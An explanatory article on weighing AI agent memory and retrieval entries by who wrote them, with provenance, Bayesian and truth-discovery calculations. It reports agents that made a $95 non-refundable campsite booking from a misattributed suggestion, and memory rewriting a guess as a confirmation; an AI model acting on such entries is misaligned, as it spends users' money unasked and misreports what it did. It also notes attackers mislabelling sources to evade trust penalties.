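# Trust by origin in the knowledge bases of AI agents: user-generated and machine-generated content

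## Where an agent's knowledge comes from and who wrote it

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and lets it use tools, such as a web search or a booking system. Training gives the model general knowledge, but nothing about a particular customer, last week's conversation or a manual that a company revised yesterday. An agent gets that information from a knowledge base, which is any store of text or records that it searches before it answers or acts. An entry is one stored item, such as a passage from the manual, a fact about the customer or a note the agent wrote for later use.

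People write some of the entries in an agent's knowledge base, and language models write others. If the agent treats all entries alike, it trusts a stranger's forum post as much as a customer's firsthand account or its own earlier guess. Trust by origin means relying more or less on an entry depending on who or what produced it and how it reached the knowledge base. This requires a reliable record of each entry's origin and some reason to think that the origin bears on whether the entry is true.

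### Writing, retrieving and answering

*Rethinking How to Remember* (2026), a preprint, describes the usual design of agent memory as a cycle of storage, retrieval and reasoning. To store a conversation, the system splits it into windows (a turn, a session or a topic), and a language model with a fixed prompt extracts the key facts from each window as short entries. When a question arrives, the system fetches the K stored entries closest to it and places them beside the question in the model's input. The model then answers from the combined text.

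"Closest" usually refers to similarity search. An embedding model turns each entry into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The question gets a vector as well, and a common score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

sim(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| |e|)

This score depends only on the question and the text of the entry. "The plan covers roaming" and "The plan does not cover roaming" are both close to the question "Does the plan cover roaming?", and the score doesn't show which is true or who wrote it. Real systems often add other signals. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), an announcement by a company that sells memory software for agents, describes a search that combines similarity with keyword matching and matching on names of people, places and concepts, none of which depends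 on who wrote the entry.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches relevant entries and places them in a language model's input before the model answers. In classical RAG, the entries come from a document collection that somebody else maintains. Persistent memory is a knowledge base that the agent itself writes to and reads from across sessions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make roughly this distinction in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, but they concede that it has blurred as retrieval systems have become more dynamic. The difference still matters a good deal for trust, because people outside the agent may have written every page of a document collection, whereas a language model words nearly every entry in a typical persistent memory, including entries whose content came from a person.

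Rewording continues after the first write, during consolidation, when a memory system rewrites conversation or documents into shorter stored facts and often merges new material with old. AWS's *Memory types*, the documentation for Amazon's agent memory service, gives the example of a customer who mentions a favourite shoe brand. The service extracts that preference in the background and retrieves it in a later conversation about running shoes. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* documents a similar service, which can extract memories from user messages, the agent's own responses and tool actions. Google's sample entry consists of an identifier, a scope (which agent, which user) and the sentence "I use Memory Bank to manage my memories." The first person makes the sentence look like a quotation, but a model may well have composed it, and the sample doesn't show whether one did. *Voice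 Agents* (2026) uses the term "provenance loss" for cases where summarising or consolidating obscures a statement's source, its time or a later correction.

### Author, channel and support

RAND's short guide *Data Provenance* quotes IBM's definition of provenance as "the historical record of data that details data's origins". For a knowledge base, provenance can be defined more specifically as the record of who or what produced an entry, which channel it arrived through, and which earlier entries it was derived from. The word "source" is too vague because it can mean any of these three things, which can vary independently.

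The author is the person or model that wrote the words. The channel is how the words reached the agent, such as through a user's message, a web page, a tool result, or a message from another agent. The support is whatever the claim was checked against, if anything.

Suppose a customer tells a support agent in chat, "My plan covers roaming." She might be recalling this from memory or reading it off her latest bill. The author and channel are the same in both cases, but the evidence differs. If she instead writes the sentence from memory on a public forum, where the agent finds it, only the channel has changed from the case where she recalled it in chat. If a language model generated the forum post, also without consulting a bill, the channel is still a web page and there is still no evidence for the claim, but the author is a machine.

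Support is the item that systems most often confuse with something else. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that merely influenced it. For example, a false entry in memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. The survey also distinguishes support from derivation. If a model made text B by transforming text A, that shows that B came from A, but not that the transformation was correct or that A warrants B. The survey's scheme builds on the web provenance standard W3C PROV, which covers use, generation and derivation but has no relation for support, because support requires somebody to compare the contents of two texts.

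*WorldLines* (2026), a preprint on robots with long-term memory, gives an example in which Bob reports that a laptop is on the sofa. The robot's memory can keep his report as evidence while marking the resulting belief as less reliable than a direct observation. The mark applies even if Bob is honest, because the robot has not looked for itself.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, go further and make support a condition of storage. They borrow the idea of source monitoring from psychology, where it covers the ability to tell what one observed from what one inferred. In their system, MEMIR, every claim x that a model extracts must keep a link to at least one verbatim stretch of the conversation:

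∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S

Here S is the set of stored verbatim stretches and sup(x) is the part of S that grounds x. On BEAM-100K, a benchmark of 20 long dialogues with 400 questions, MEMIR averaged 48.26 points against 40.68 for the best rival, with GPT-4.1-mini as the underlying model and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The comparison is between whole systems, so it does not isolate the effect of the support rule. The rule guarantees only that somebody in the conversation said something to ground the claim, so a customer's mistaken statement about her plan also satisfies it.

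### What people write

User-generated content can be a user statement, which the agent's own user told it, or a public post, which a member of the public wrote on a site the agent reads. A user statement arrives in a conversation that the application can usually tie to an account, and it often concerns things the user is well placed to know, such as her own preferences or what she has already tried. A public post may come from anyone and concern anyone's situation, and the agent normally cannot ask its author a follow-up question.

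"The agent's own user" may be more than one person. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, warns the model in its memory instructions that text in the memory file may be outdated, incorrect or written by someone other than the current user. Because people share accounts and devices, text from another user is an everyday problem as well as a security one. *Voice Agents* notes that a retrieved preference may not belong to the person now speaking.

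A pasted chatbot answer is harder to classify. A customer asks an outside chatbot about her plan and pastes the reply into the support chat without comment. The channel is a user turn but the author is a model, so the entry is both a user statement and machine-generated content. The agent can't know whether she checked the reply, or even read it, unless it asks. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) offers a partial remedy in its extraction prompt, which instructs the model to separate reported content from the claimant and to mark each claim as direct, reported, an assumption, an intention or advice. With such a schema, the entry could read "the customer reports a chatbot's answer that the plan covers roaming" if she mentions the chatbot. If she doesn't, the schema can at best record a direct claim by the customer, which gives the right channel but misidentifies the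 author.

### What models write

Machine-generated content is text written by a language model, whether that model is part of the agent itself, another agent or an outside system. A reading that a tool copies from a database does not count, even though a machine delivers it.

Much of an agent's knowledge consists of its own inferences. In an example from LangChain's instructions, a user asks for code, gets it in Python, and then asks for it in JavaScript. The agent saves to memory that the user prefers code examples in JavaScript. That's a reasonable guess, but the agent has inferred a standing preference from a single request.

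*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports a worse case from its experiments. An assistant suggested audiobooks narrated by their authors over ones narrated by celebrities. The user didn't respond to the suggestion and instead asked when her passport expired. LangMem, a memory library, stored the suggestion as the user's own choice. In another case from the preprint, an assistant offered to book campsites automatically as they became available, and again got no answer. When the researchers added only that suggestion to memory, all three agents went ahead with a booking with a $95 non-refundable deposit. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often such errors happen, but they do show that a misattributed entry can lead an agent to spend a person's money.

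It is still useful to store what the agent said, because people ask agents what they said or did. Mem0 changed its algorithm in 2026 so that facts generated by the agent go into memory "with equal weight"; the old version had often ignored statements such as "I've booked your flight for March 3". Mem0 reports that its score rose from 46.4 to 98.2 on questions in the LongMemEval benchmark about what the assistant had said within a single session. The company tested its own product and changed several other things at once, so the exact size of the gain should be treated with some caution. But "equal weight" applies both to an action the agent took, which a booking system can confirm, and to a recommendation or a guess, which nothing has confirmed.

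A model's summary of human text is machine-written but based on a person's words. If a model condenses ten statements by one customer into a single entry, the author is the model, the channel is the agent's own write to memory, and the support is the ten statements, which still amount to one person's word. Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, store such summaries separately from facts about the world, the agent's own experiences and its opinions. Their examples happen to show why this is useful. The sample world fact is that Alice works at Google in Mountain View on the AI team, while the sample summary describes her as a software engineer specialising in machine learning. "Software engineer" may have come from another entry, or the model may have filled it in, and a reader who sees only the summary can't tell which. However, the four categories sort entries by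 the kind of claim, not by who made it, so Alice's employer counts as an objective fact about the world even if the only evidence is that somebody said so in a chat.

Text written by other models reaches the agent through web pages, tool results and messages from other agents. A search tool may return a web page that a model wrote, while a billing tool may return a row from the company's database. Both arrive as tool results, so a rule to trust tool results would treat them alike. Rules based on channel can also fail when content moves from one channel to another. According to AWS's *User preference memory strategy*, the service extracts preferences only from user and assistant messages, which excludes raw tool output. But if the assistant repeats the web page in its reply, that content becomes eligible for storage.

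### Three entries on one customer's plan

A customer asks a mobile operator's AI support agent whether her plan covers roaming in Switzerland, and the agent's search returns three entries.

| Entry | Author | Channel | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My plan covers Switzerland." | The customer | Her turn in a chat last March | Her memory of an earlier trip |
| "They dropped Switzerland from that plan in January." | A member of the public | A page on a user forum | None that the agent can see |
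| "The customer's plan probably covers Switzerland." | The agent's own model | The agent's write to memory | A remark by the customer that she was going to Zurich |

Agreement between two of the three doesn't settle the question, because the guess rests on a travel plan, and plenty of people travel to Zurich without roaming cover. The customer's statement isn't automatically right either. She knows where she has been, but she may have missed a change in the terms, which a stranger on a forum might report correctly.

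The operator's billing system presumably holds the answer. Zep, another supplier of agent memory, advises in its *Memory security best practices* that applications take sensitive values from an authenticated system of record instead of copying them from memory. When the agent can reach such a system, looking up the value there is better than weighing entries against each other. But much of what agents store, including preferences, fixes already tried and reports of faults, isn't in any system of record, so the agent has to work with entries like these.

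A system might give each of the three origins a trust weight, a number that raises or lowers the influence of its entries, but it needs some way to set that number.

The next question is when to demote an entry, which means lowering its rank, quarantining it or retiring it, without necessarily deleting it. Perhaps the customer's statement, the forum post and the guess should not all be demoted at the same estimated reliability, since wrongly demoting one may do more harm than wrongly demoting another.

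Suppose the agent retrieves the guess that a customer's plan probably covers Switzerland, tells her that it does, and the next round of consolidation stores "Agent confirmed Swiss roaming for this customer." The new entry omits "probably" and appears to record a confirmation that nobody made. The labelling rules of *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, forbid this kind of rewriting even where later text proves the guess right. An agent without such a rule will find the confirmation the next time the customer asks, and may repeat it as fact.

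## What an entry's origin says about its truth

An agent that gives a customer's statement more weight than a forum post is relying on four premises:

1. Some origins produce true entries more often than others.
2. The difference holds for the topic of the question at hand.
3. The knowledge base records each entry's origin correctly.
4. Entries that agree arrived at their claim independently.

The fourth matters only when the agent counts several agreeing entries as stronger evidence than one. All four can fail in quite ordinary situations.

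### How far one entry should move a belief

Bayes' rule turns the reliability of a source into a change in belief. In odds form:

odds after the entry = odds before the entry × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the source would make it if it were false. Suppose a customer remembers yes-or-no facts about her plan correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is right, and the agent starts with even odds that the plan covers Switzerland. Her "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds become 4 to 1. Three independent entries that agree and are equally reliable would raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. Three copies of her entry would leave them at 4 to 1, because the copies would exist whether or not she was right. Whether the agent should act on odds of 4 to 1 depends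 on how much harm a mistake would do.

The starting odds matter too. If only one plan in twenty covers Switzerland, the odds start at 1 to 19, and her "yes" raises them to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. She is probably wrong about this, even though she is a fairly good source.

This example assumes that the source is equally accurate whichever answer is right. Suppose instead that 80% of the operator's plans include roaming and that a regular on the forum answers "yes" to everyone who asks. He is also right 80% of the time, but he would have said "yes" even if the plan didn't include roaming, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and his post carries no information. The number of possible answers also matters. If a question has ten equally tempting wrong answers, a source that is right 60% of the time gives any particular wrong answer only 4% of the time. Its likelihood ratio against that answer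 is 15, whereas on a yes-or-no question it would be 1.5.

A trust weight and a reliability are different numbers. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a small study with 120 health documents and ten queries, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiply each document's search score by a weight for its type: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.40 for user-generated text and 0.30 for AI-generated text. They chose these weights by judgement and don't claim they are optimal. Such weights can rank entries, but they can't be accuracies on yes-or-no questions, because if a source were right only 30% of the time, its answer would be evidence for the opposite answer.

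### Whether origins differ in reliability

Who makes a claim doesn't determine whether it is true, so an agent should judge the claim itself when it can look it up in a system of record. When it can't, the entry's origin is useful as evidence about how the entry came to exist.

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested filtering by source authority on 120 yes-or-no questions with ten web documents each. Five open-weight models scored the authority of each document's source from its web address alone, and the highest-scoring documents went to the model that wrote the answer. Accuracy was 63% to 77%, compared with 51% to 58% without a filter. For every model, filtering by authority worked better than filtering by relevance or usefulness. But *AuthorityBench* deliberately used topics prone to misinformation and mixed prominent sites with obscure ones, which favours a filter based on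 the source. The gain on an ordinary company's documents could be much smaller.

Prominence is also a poor substitute for reliability. RAND lists citation counts and institutional affiliation among the signals for scoring a source. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) compared PageRank, which scores a page by the links it receives from other important pages, with its own estimates of how often websites get facts right. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half by estimated accuracy. Dong and colleagues also checked 100 sites with high accuracy scores by hand and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

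### Human and machine content, topic by topic

A rule that gives human content more weight than machine content works much better on some topics than on others.

Trust by origin works best for a user's own preferences. A customer who says she prefers email to phone calls is close to being the final authority on that preference, while a model's inference of it from two emails is a guess. Her statement can still go out of date, so its age matters as well as its origin.

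A user is the best source on whether her stomach hurts, but not on why. Yao and colleagues give the example of whether drinking water with meals dilutes gastric juices enough to affect digestion. The Mayo Clinic states that it causes no problem, while some lifestyle blogs claim that it hinders digestion. If people wrote all of these pages, the label "human" doesn't distinguish them, and a user who repeats the blogs' claim adds no medical evidence.

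A model's summary of a supplied document can be more reliable than a person's recollection. If the document is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no facts, and the summary preserves its answer 97% of the time and otherwise reverses it, the summary is right 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03, or about 92% of the time. These figures are illustrative, but in general a summary inherits the document's errors and adds some of its own. Anyone who still has the document can check for the added errors.

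The rule is more justified when a model answers from memory, without sources, though accuracy then varies widely. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a preprint, reports 90.5% accuracy for its best model on multiple-choice questions. In another preprint, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) took the most common of 50 answers from GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. That answer was correct for 48% of the cases on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and for 17% on AIME, a mathematics competition. These exam scores can't be assumed to apply to a support chat, but they show that the label "machine" can cover accuracies from below 20% to above 90%.

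The objection to the second premise is therefore largely correct for broad labels, because the average reliability of people or of models may be far from their reliability on a particular question. The natural remedy is to estimate reliability separately for each topic, which requires much more data.

### When the recorded origin is wrong

The agent can base an entry's trust weight only on the entry's recorded origin. In the audiobook case described earlier, the memory library recorded an assistant's suggestion as the user's own choice, so a rule that favoured user statements would have made the error worse.

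Ordinary filing errors are manageable if the developer measures how accurate the entries with a given label are, instead of assuming that the label is always correct. Suppose users' statements about their preferences are right 95% of the time, a model's guesses are right 55% of the time, and one in ten entries labelled "user" is really a guess. Entries labelled "user" are then right 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 91% of the time. Those are odds of about 10 to 1, which are still useful but well below the 19 to 1 that would hold if every label were correct.

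This doesn't help against an attacker who chooses which entries to mislabel. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon concede that an attacker who can put a high-reliability label on a misleading document avoids their penalty entirely.

An entry can also be labeled with the correct source but contain a claim that the source never made. Dong and colleagues worked with facts that 16 extraction programs had pulled from web pages, and their earlier research had found that extraction errors were far more common than errors on the pages. They illustrate the problem with eight pages and five extraction programs. Four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Because some of the programs misread the pages, the output contains twelve extractions for each country. If every pairing of a page and a program counts as a source, the result is a tie. Their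 model instead estimates separately whether a page makes a claim and whether the claim is true, and it gives "USA" a probability of 0.995.

Agent memory has the same problem. If a customer writes "I'd like a plan that covers Switzerland" and consolidation stores "The customer's plan covers Switzerland", a system that scores only origins will lower the customer's reliability score for the model's mistake.

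### When agreeing entries share their errors

Strict independence is rare. The customer and the forum poster may both have read the same outdated leaflet, and a critic could conclude that the 64-to-1 calculation never applies. That is true of the exact figure, but the agent can discount agreement without ignoring it. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the second copies the first with probability c and otherwise answers independently. The likelihood ratio for their agreement is

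4 × (0.8 + 0.2c) / (0.2 + 0.8c)

It is 16 if the second source never copies, 6 if it copies half the time, and 4 if it always copies. Copying half the time therefore removes most of the second entry's value.

Language models can share errors without copying from one another. The peer-reviewed study *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. A second opinion from another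 leading company's model may therefore be less independent than one would hope.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they leave out how often two models fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), a preprint, uses a measure that reflects both how often two models fail together and how often they then give the same wrong answer. It pairs up sampled answers from the two models and divides the number of pairs with the same wrong answer by the number of pairs with at least one wrong answer. For example, two models might each miss 20 questions out of 100 and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss. The measure is about 7% if their misses are independent, since they then share only about 4, and 60% if they miss the same 20 questions.

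In the study of Colombian law, shared errors made majority voting less accurate. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. If 15 independent sources were each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

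Asking one model repeatedly is even closer to copying an entry. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had drawn from three GPT-4.1 models. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement still correlated positively with correctness in every condition, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. In a smaller exploratory check, the two smallest of three Claude models also shared wrong answers with GPT models more often than chance would predict.

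The same problem affects systems that use one model to verify entries written by another. Kim and colleagues had models grade the answers of other models, and each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A second model's approval is some evidence that an entry is true, but it should count for much less than confirmation from an independent record.

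### Estimating reliability and truth together

The calculations so far assumed that each source's reliability was known. Usually it isn't, and often the agent has only conflicting claims to work from. Truth discovery algorithms estimate the reliability of sources and the truth of claims together. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes their shared principle: a source gains weight when its claims appear true, and a claim appears more likely to be true when sources with high weight support it. The algorithms start with a guess about the sources, then alternately re-estimate the claims and the sources until the estimates settle.

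*Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web* (2007) introduced TruthFinder, an early example. As *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) restates the method, a source's trustworthiness T is the average confidence of its claims, and a claim's basic score is the sum of −ln(1 − T) over the sources that make it. At T = 0.8, each source adds 1.61, so three sources add 4.83. If their errors are independent, that score corresponds to a 0.8% chance that all three are wrong.

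Google's Knowledge-Based Trust uses a Bayesian rule from Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009). If a question has one true answer and n possible false ones, a source with accuracy A casts a vote of

ln( nA / (1 − A) )

The algorithm adds the votes for each answer, takes the exponential of each sum, and divides each result by the total over all possible answers to get probabilities. It then updates each source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims.

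A small table in Li and colleagues' survey, in which three sources disagree about the birthplaces of six politicians, can illustrate Google's rule. If every source starts with an accuracy of 0.8 and every question has ten false answers, one vote equals ln 40, or 3.69. When two sources agree and the third differs, the shared answer gets a weight of 40 × 40 = 1,600, the third source's answer gets 40, and each of the nine other answers gets 1. The shared answer therefore has a probability of 1,600/1,649, or 0.97. When all three disagree, each of their answers has a probability of 40/128, or 0.31.

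| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia (0.97) | Virginia (0.97) | Maryland (0.02) |
| Lincoln | Illinois (0.02) | Kentucky (0.97) | Kentucky (0.97) |
| Gandhi | Delhi (0.31) | Porbandar (0.31) | Mumbai (0.31) |
| Kennedy | Texas (0.02) | Massachusetts (0.97) | Massachusetts (0.97) |
| Obama | Kenya (0.97) | Hawaii (0.02) | Kenya (0.97) |
| Roosevelt | Georgia (0.02) | New York (0.97) | New York (0.97) |
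| **New accuracy** | **0.39** | **0.70** | **0.70** |

The second iteration repeats the first step with the new accuracies, which give Source 1 much less weight. Delhi drops from 31% to 10%, while Porbandar and Mumbai rise to 38% each. Kenya drops from 97% to 82%, and Hawaii rises from 2% to 13%.

The survey uses its table to show truth discovery arriving at the correct answers, Porbandar and Hawaii, although only Source 2 gives them. But no method that treats the sources alike at the start can reach those answers from these six rows. If Source 2 is swapped with Source 3, and Washington with Obama, the pattern of agreement is exactly the same, so a method needs information from outside the rows to prefer Source 2. If a check against known facts had put Source 2's accuracy at 0.95 before the second round, Hawaii would lead Kenya by 54% to 43%, and Porbandar would have 83%.

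Google's experiments also show that it helps to start with some verified facts. When Dong and colleagues set the starting accuracies from Freebase, a database of known facts, instead of using a default of 0.8, the average squared error of their main model's truth estimates fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied much of the answer key, so the comparison may overstate the benefit.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024, published at EMNLP 2025) introduces RA-RAG, a system that estimates each source's reliability and takes a majority vote weighted by those estimates, so a correct minority answer can win. In one test with seven increasingly hard conditions, accuracy fell from 0.560 to 0.168 for plain RAG and from 0.738 to 0.552 for RA-RAG.

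### Finding the copies

The basic algorithms treat every source as independent. If Source 3 had copied "Kenya" from Source 1, their two votes should count as one. *Data Fusion* (2015) defines copying as two sources deriving the same part of their data from a common source, either directly or through other sources. The common source may be one of the two.

Shared mistakes are the best sign of it. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) gives the reason: two independent sources will often give the same true value, but they will rarely hit on the same false one. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) puts numbers on this with an example about the capitals of US states. If a copier takes any given value from the original with probability s, a shared value multiplies the odds of copying by

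(1 − s) + s × P(the original gives the value) / P(both give it independently)

In the example, s is 0.8, there are 50 possible false values, and each source is right only 20% of the time. If the two sources share one value that is almost certainly false, the odds of copying are multiplied by about 49. By the same formula, a shared true value would multiply the odds by 4.2, or by only 1.2 if each source were right 80% of the time. Copying from a good source is therefore harder to detect, and the copies can be mistaken for independent confirmation.

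With language models, the test of shared errors can strongly suggest copying where there was none. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and they knew of no public connection between the two. It is sensible for an agent to weight the answers of such models as if they came from one source, but it would be a mistake to record one answer as derived from the other.

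### Scores by topic and the data they need

Suppose a customer is right 98% of the time about her own preferences and 60% of the time about her contract, and makes equally many claims of each kind. Her overall score is 79%, which on yes-or-no questions gives odds of about 3.8 to 1 for anything she says. The correct odds are 49 to 1 for a preference and 1.5 to 1 for a contract term, so the single score greatly understates her reliability on the first and overstates it on the second. A single score for all human content, or for all machine content, combines claims that differ even more.

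Finer scores require more checking because each one needs its own evidence. An estimate of 80% has a standard error of about 18 percentage points with five checked entries and 4 points with 100. Scoring three origins separately on ten topics makes 30 scores, so 100 checks for each would require 3,000 checked entries.

Google faced this problem on the web, where 74% of URLs yielded fewer than five extracted facts. Its algorithm first scores each page separately for each type of fact, such as dates of birth. If a page has too few facts of that type, the algorithm pools all facts of that type from the website, and if those are still too few, it pools all the site's facts. The team set the minimum at five facts, and lowering it to two increased the calibration error by 29%.

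A gentler way to pool is to count the general score as a fixed number of earlier observations. If a source is right 80% of the time overall and this counts as ten observations, one correct claim out of four on a new topic gives an estimated accuracy of (8 + 1)/(10 + 4), or 64%, on that topic. As more claims on the topic are checked, the general score affects the estimate less.

The claims that are checked also have to resemble those the agent will rely on. When Dong and colleagues checked 100 high-scoring sites by hand, 12 had too few non-trivial facts. Their example of a trivial fact is a Hindi film site stating that its films are in Hindi. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) found a related problem, that sparse ground truth biases comparisons between truth discovery methods. For a support agent, billing lookups can verify contract terms and the customer can confirm her preferences. Complaints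 are easier to collect, but they mostly reveal errors that cost somebody money, so a score based on them will make every origin look worse than it is.

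## How language models respond to a named source

The simplest way to use an entry's origin is to write it beside the entry and let the model decide how much to trust the entry. When the customer asks about Switzerland, the application could label the three entries "customer, in chat", "public forum" and "assistant's own note". This method requires no reliability estimates, but it works only if the labels change the model's answer in the right direction and by roughly the right amount.

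Researchers have several ways to measure how a model responds to a named source, and the results often conflict. Some ask the model which source is more credible, which measures its stated trust. Others label claims with sources and record which claim the model adopts in its answer. Others have the model choose a news story, product or paper, and record which sources reach the user. Stated trust matters to an operator only if it predicts the model's answers and choices.

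### Conflicting facts that differ only in their label

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They changed one attribute at a time, such as a date of birth or a headquarters, in descriptions of 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities. This produced 7,440 pairs of equally plausible descriptions that contradict each other. They also invented the sources: newspapers with names like "The [town] Herald", government offices such as a civil registry, social media handles and ordinary personal names. The models therefore could not rely on remembered facts or the reputation of a particular newspaper.

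Each prompt showed the two descriptions as tables and asked a question with two possible answers, A and B. The researchers read off the model's probability of answering A, first without sources and then with table A attributed to one source and table B to another. Their metric is the difference:

source preference = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

If a model gives option A a probability of 50% without sources, and 62% when A is attributed to a government office and B to a social media user, its preference for the government office is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the no-source figure removes the effect of anything else that makes the model favour A. Each pair also appeared in both orders, because models tend to favour an option because of its position.

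All 13 models favoured a table with any source over one marked "No source available". In the combined ranking, government came first, newspapers second, and named people and social media users tied for last. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Between sources of the same type, every model leaned towards the newspaper with the larger circulation and the social media account with more followers. A person's age, sex or academic title had only weak effects.

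That order is a defensible default for facts about strangers, but a poor one for a customer's own preferences. Schuster and colleagues say that no ranking of sources is right in every context, and cite a classic experiment in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

Models take some account of whether a source suits the topic. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) is a peer-reviewed study of 12 models. The models were shown pairs of papers with equivalent content but different journal names and asked which to recommend for a seminar. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons for papers about health and 19% for papers about computer vision. Similarly, the retailer Best Buy won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. But the models also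 ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist machine translation conference for papers in computational linguistics.

In the experiment with fictional facts, nothing in either table showed which was true, so a careful reader would decline to answer. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it less than 4% probability, with or without sources. Adding sources had opposite effects on two of the models that were more likely to decline. The probability of declining fell from 59% to 46% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but rose from 46% to 56% for the 14-billion version. A weak label on both entries therefore doesn't reliably make a model decline to answer.

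### Repeating a weak source

As the earlier calculation showed, three copies of one customer's statement change the odds no more than one copy does. Models given labelled text, however, are swayed by repetition. Schuster and colleagues showed models a government table and a conflicting social media table, then showed the social media table twice, naming the same user both times. Every model switched to the social media version. The repetition moved the preference metric by 30 points on average, although it added no new source or evidence.

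Two variations help to explain the switch. When two social media users each had their own copy of the table, the shift was 34 points, hardly more than when one user's table was repeated. When the researchers instead named both users above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models kept to the government version. Both prompts contain the same evidence, two users against one office, but the first includes the users' table twice. The models responded mostly to the amount of text and very little to the number of people behind it.

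That is a problem for an agent's knowledge base, where consolidation may have written the same guess into several entries. A simple precaution is to merge entries that make the same claim and list each source once. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing duplicates would solve the problem in their test, where the copies are identical. Real entries often repeat a claim in different words, and a merge that discards the sources would also discard evidence that independent sources agree.

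Instructions helped less. The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The bias shrank, but in most cases repetition still changed the original ranking.

Training worked better on the one model Schuster and colleagues tried, Gemma-3-4B. They trained a copy of it to give the same probabilities for a prompt with a repeated table as the original gave without the repetition. This goal made up 80% of the training loss, and the other 20% kept the copy's answers to ordinary prompts close to the original's. Training used only newspapers and named people as sources, while the test used government offices and social media users. When a government table conflicted with an unsourced one, training combined with an instruction to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points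 to 9.6. The preference for the government table without repetition fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. Subtracting the repetition effect from this preference shows that when the unsourced table was repeated, the original model favoured it by about 16 points, while the trained model still favoured the government table by about 12. The result comes from short tables and two-option questions, and the researchers don't know whether it carries over to realistic retrieval.

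### Human and machine as labels

An operator who distrusts machine-generated content might label it as such. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested how four models (Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1) respond to answers attributed to people and to other models. They used 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets, covering reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. To each question they added a line stating that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had given a particular answer. That answer was correct half the time for each type of source.

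With nine respondents who were all wrong, the models followed experts far more often than other models:

| Task | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Without any added line, the models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong, so citing nine experts roughly tripled the error rate. If nine independent experts were each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their agreement would multiply the odds that their answer was correct by 4 to the ninth power, or about 262,000. A model that took the label at face value should therefore nearly always follow them. The experiment shows that a false label does harm, but it would be unfair to call the models gullible, because they give even a strong label much less weight than its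 literal meaning would justify.

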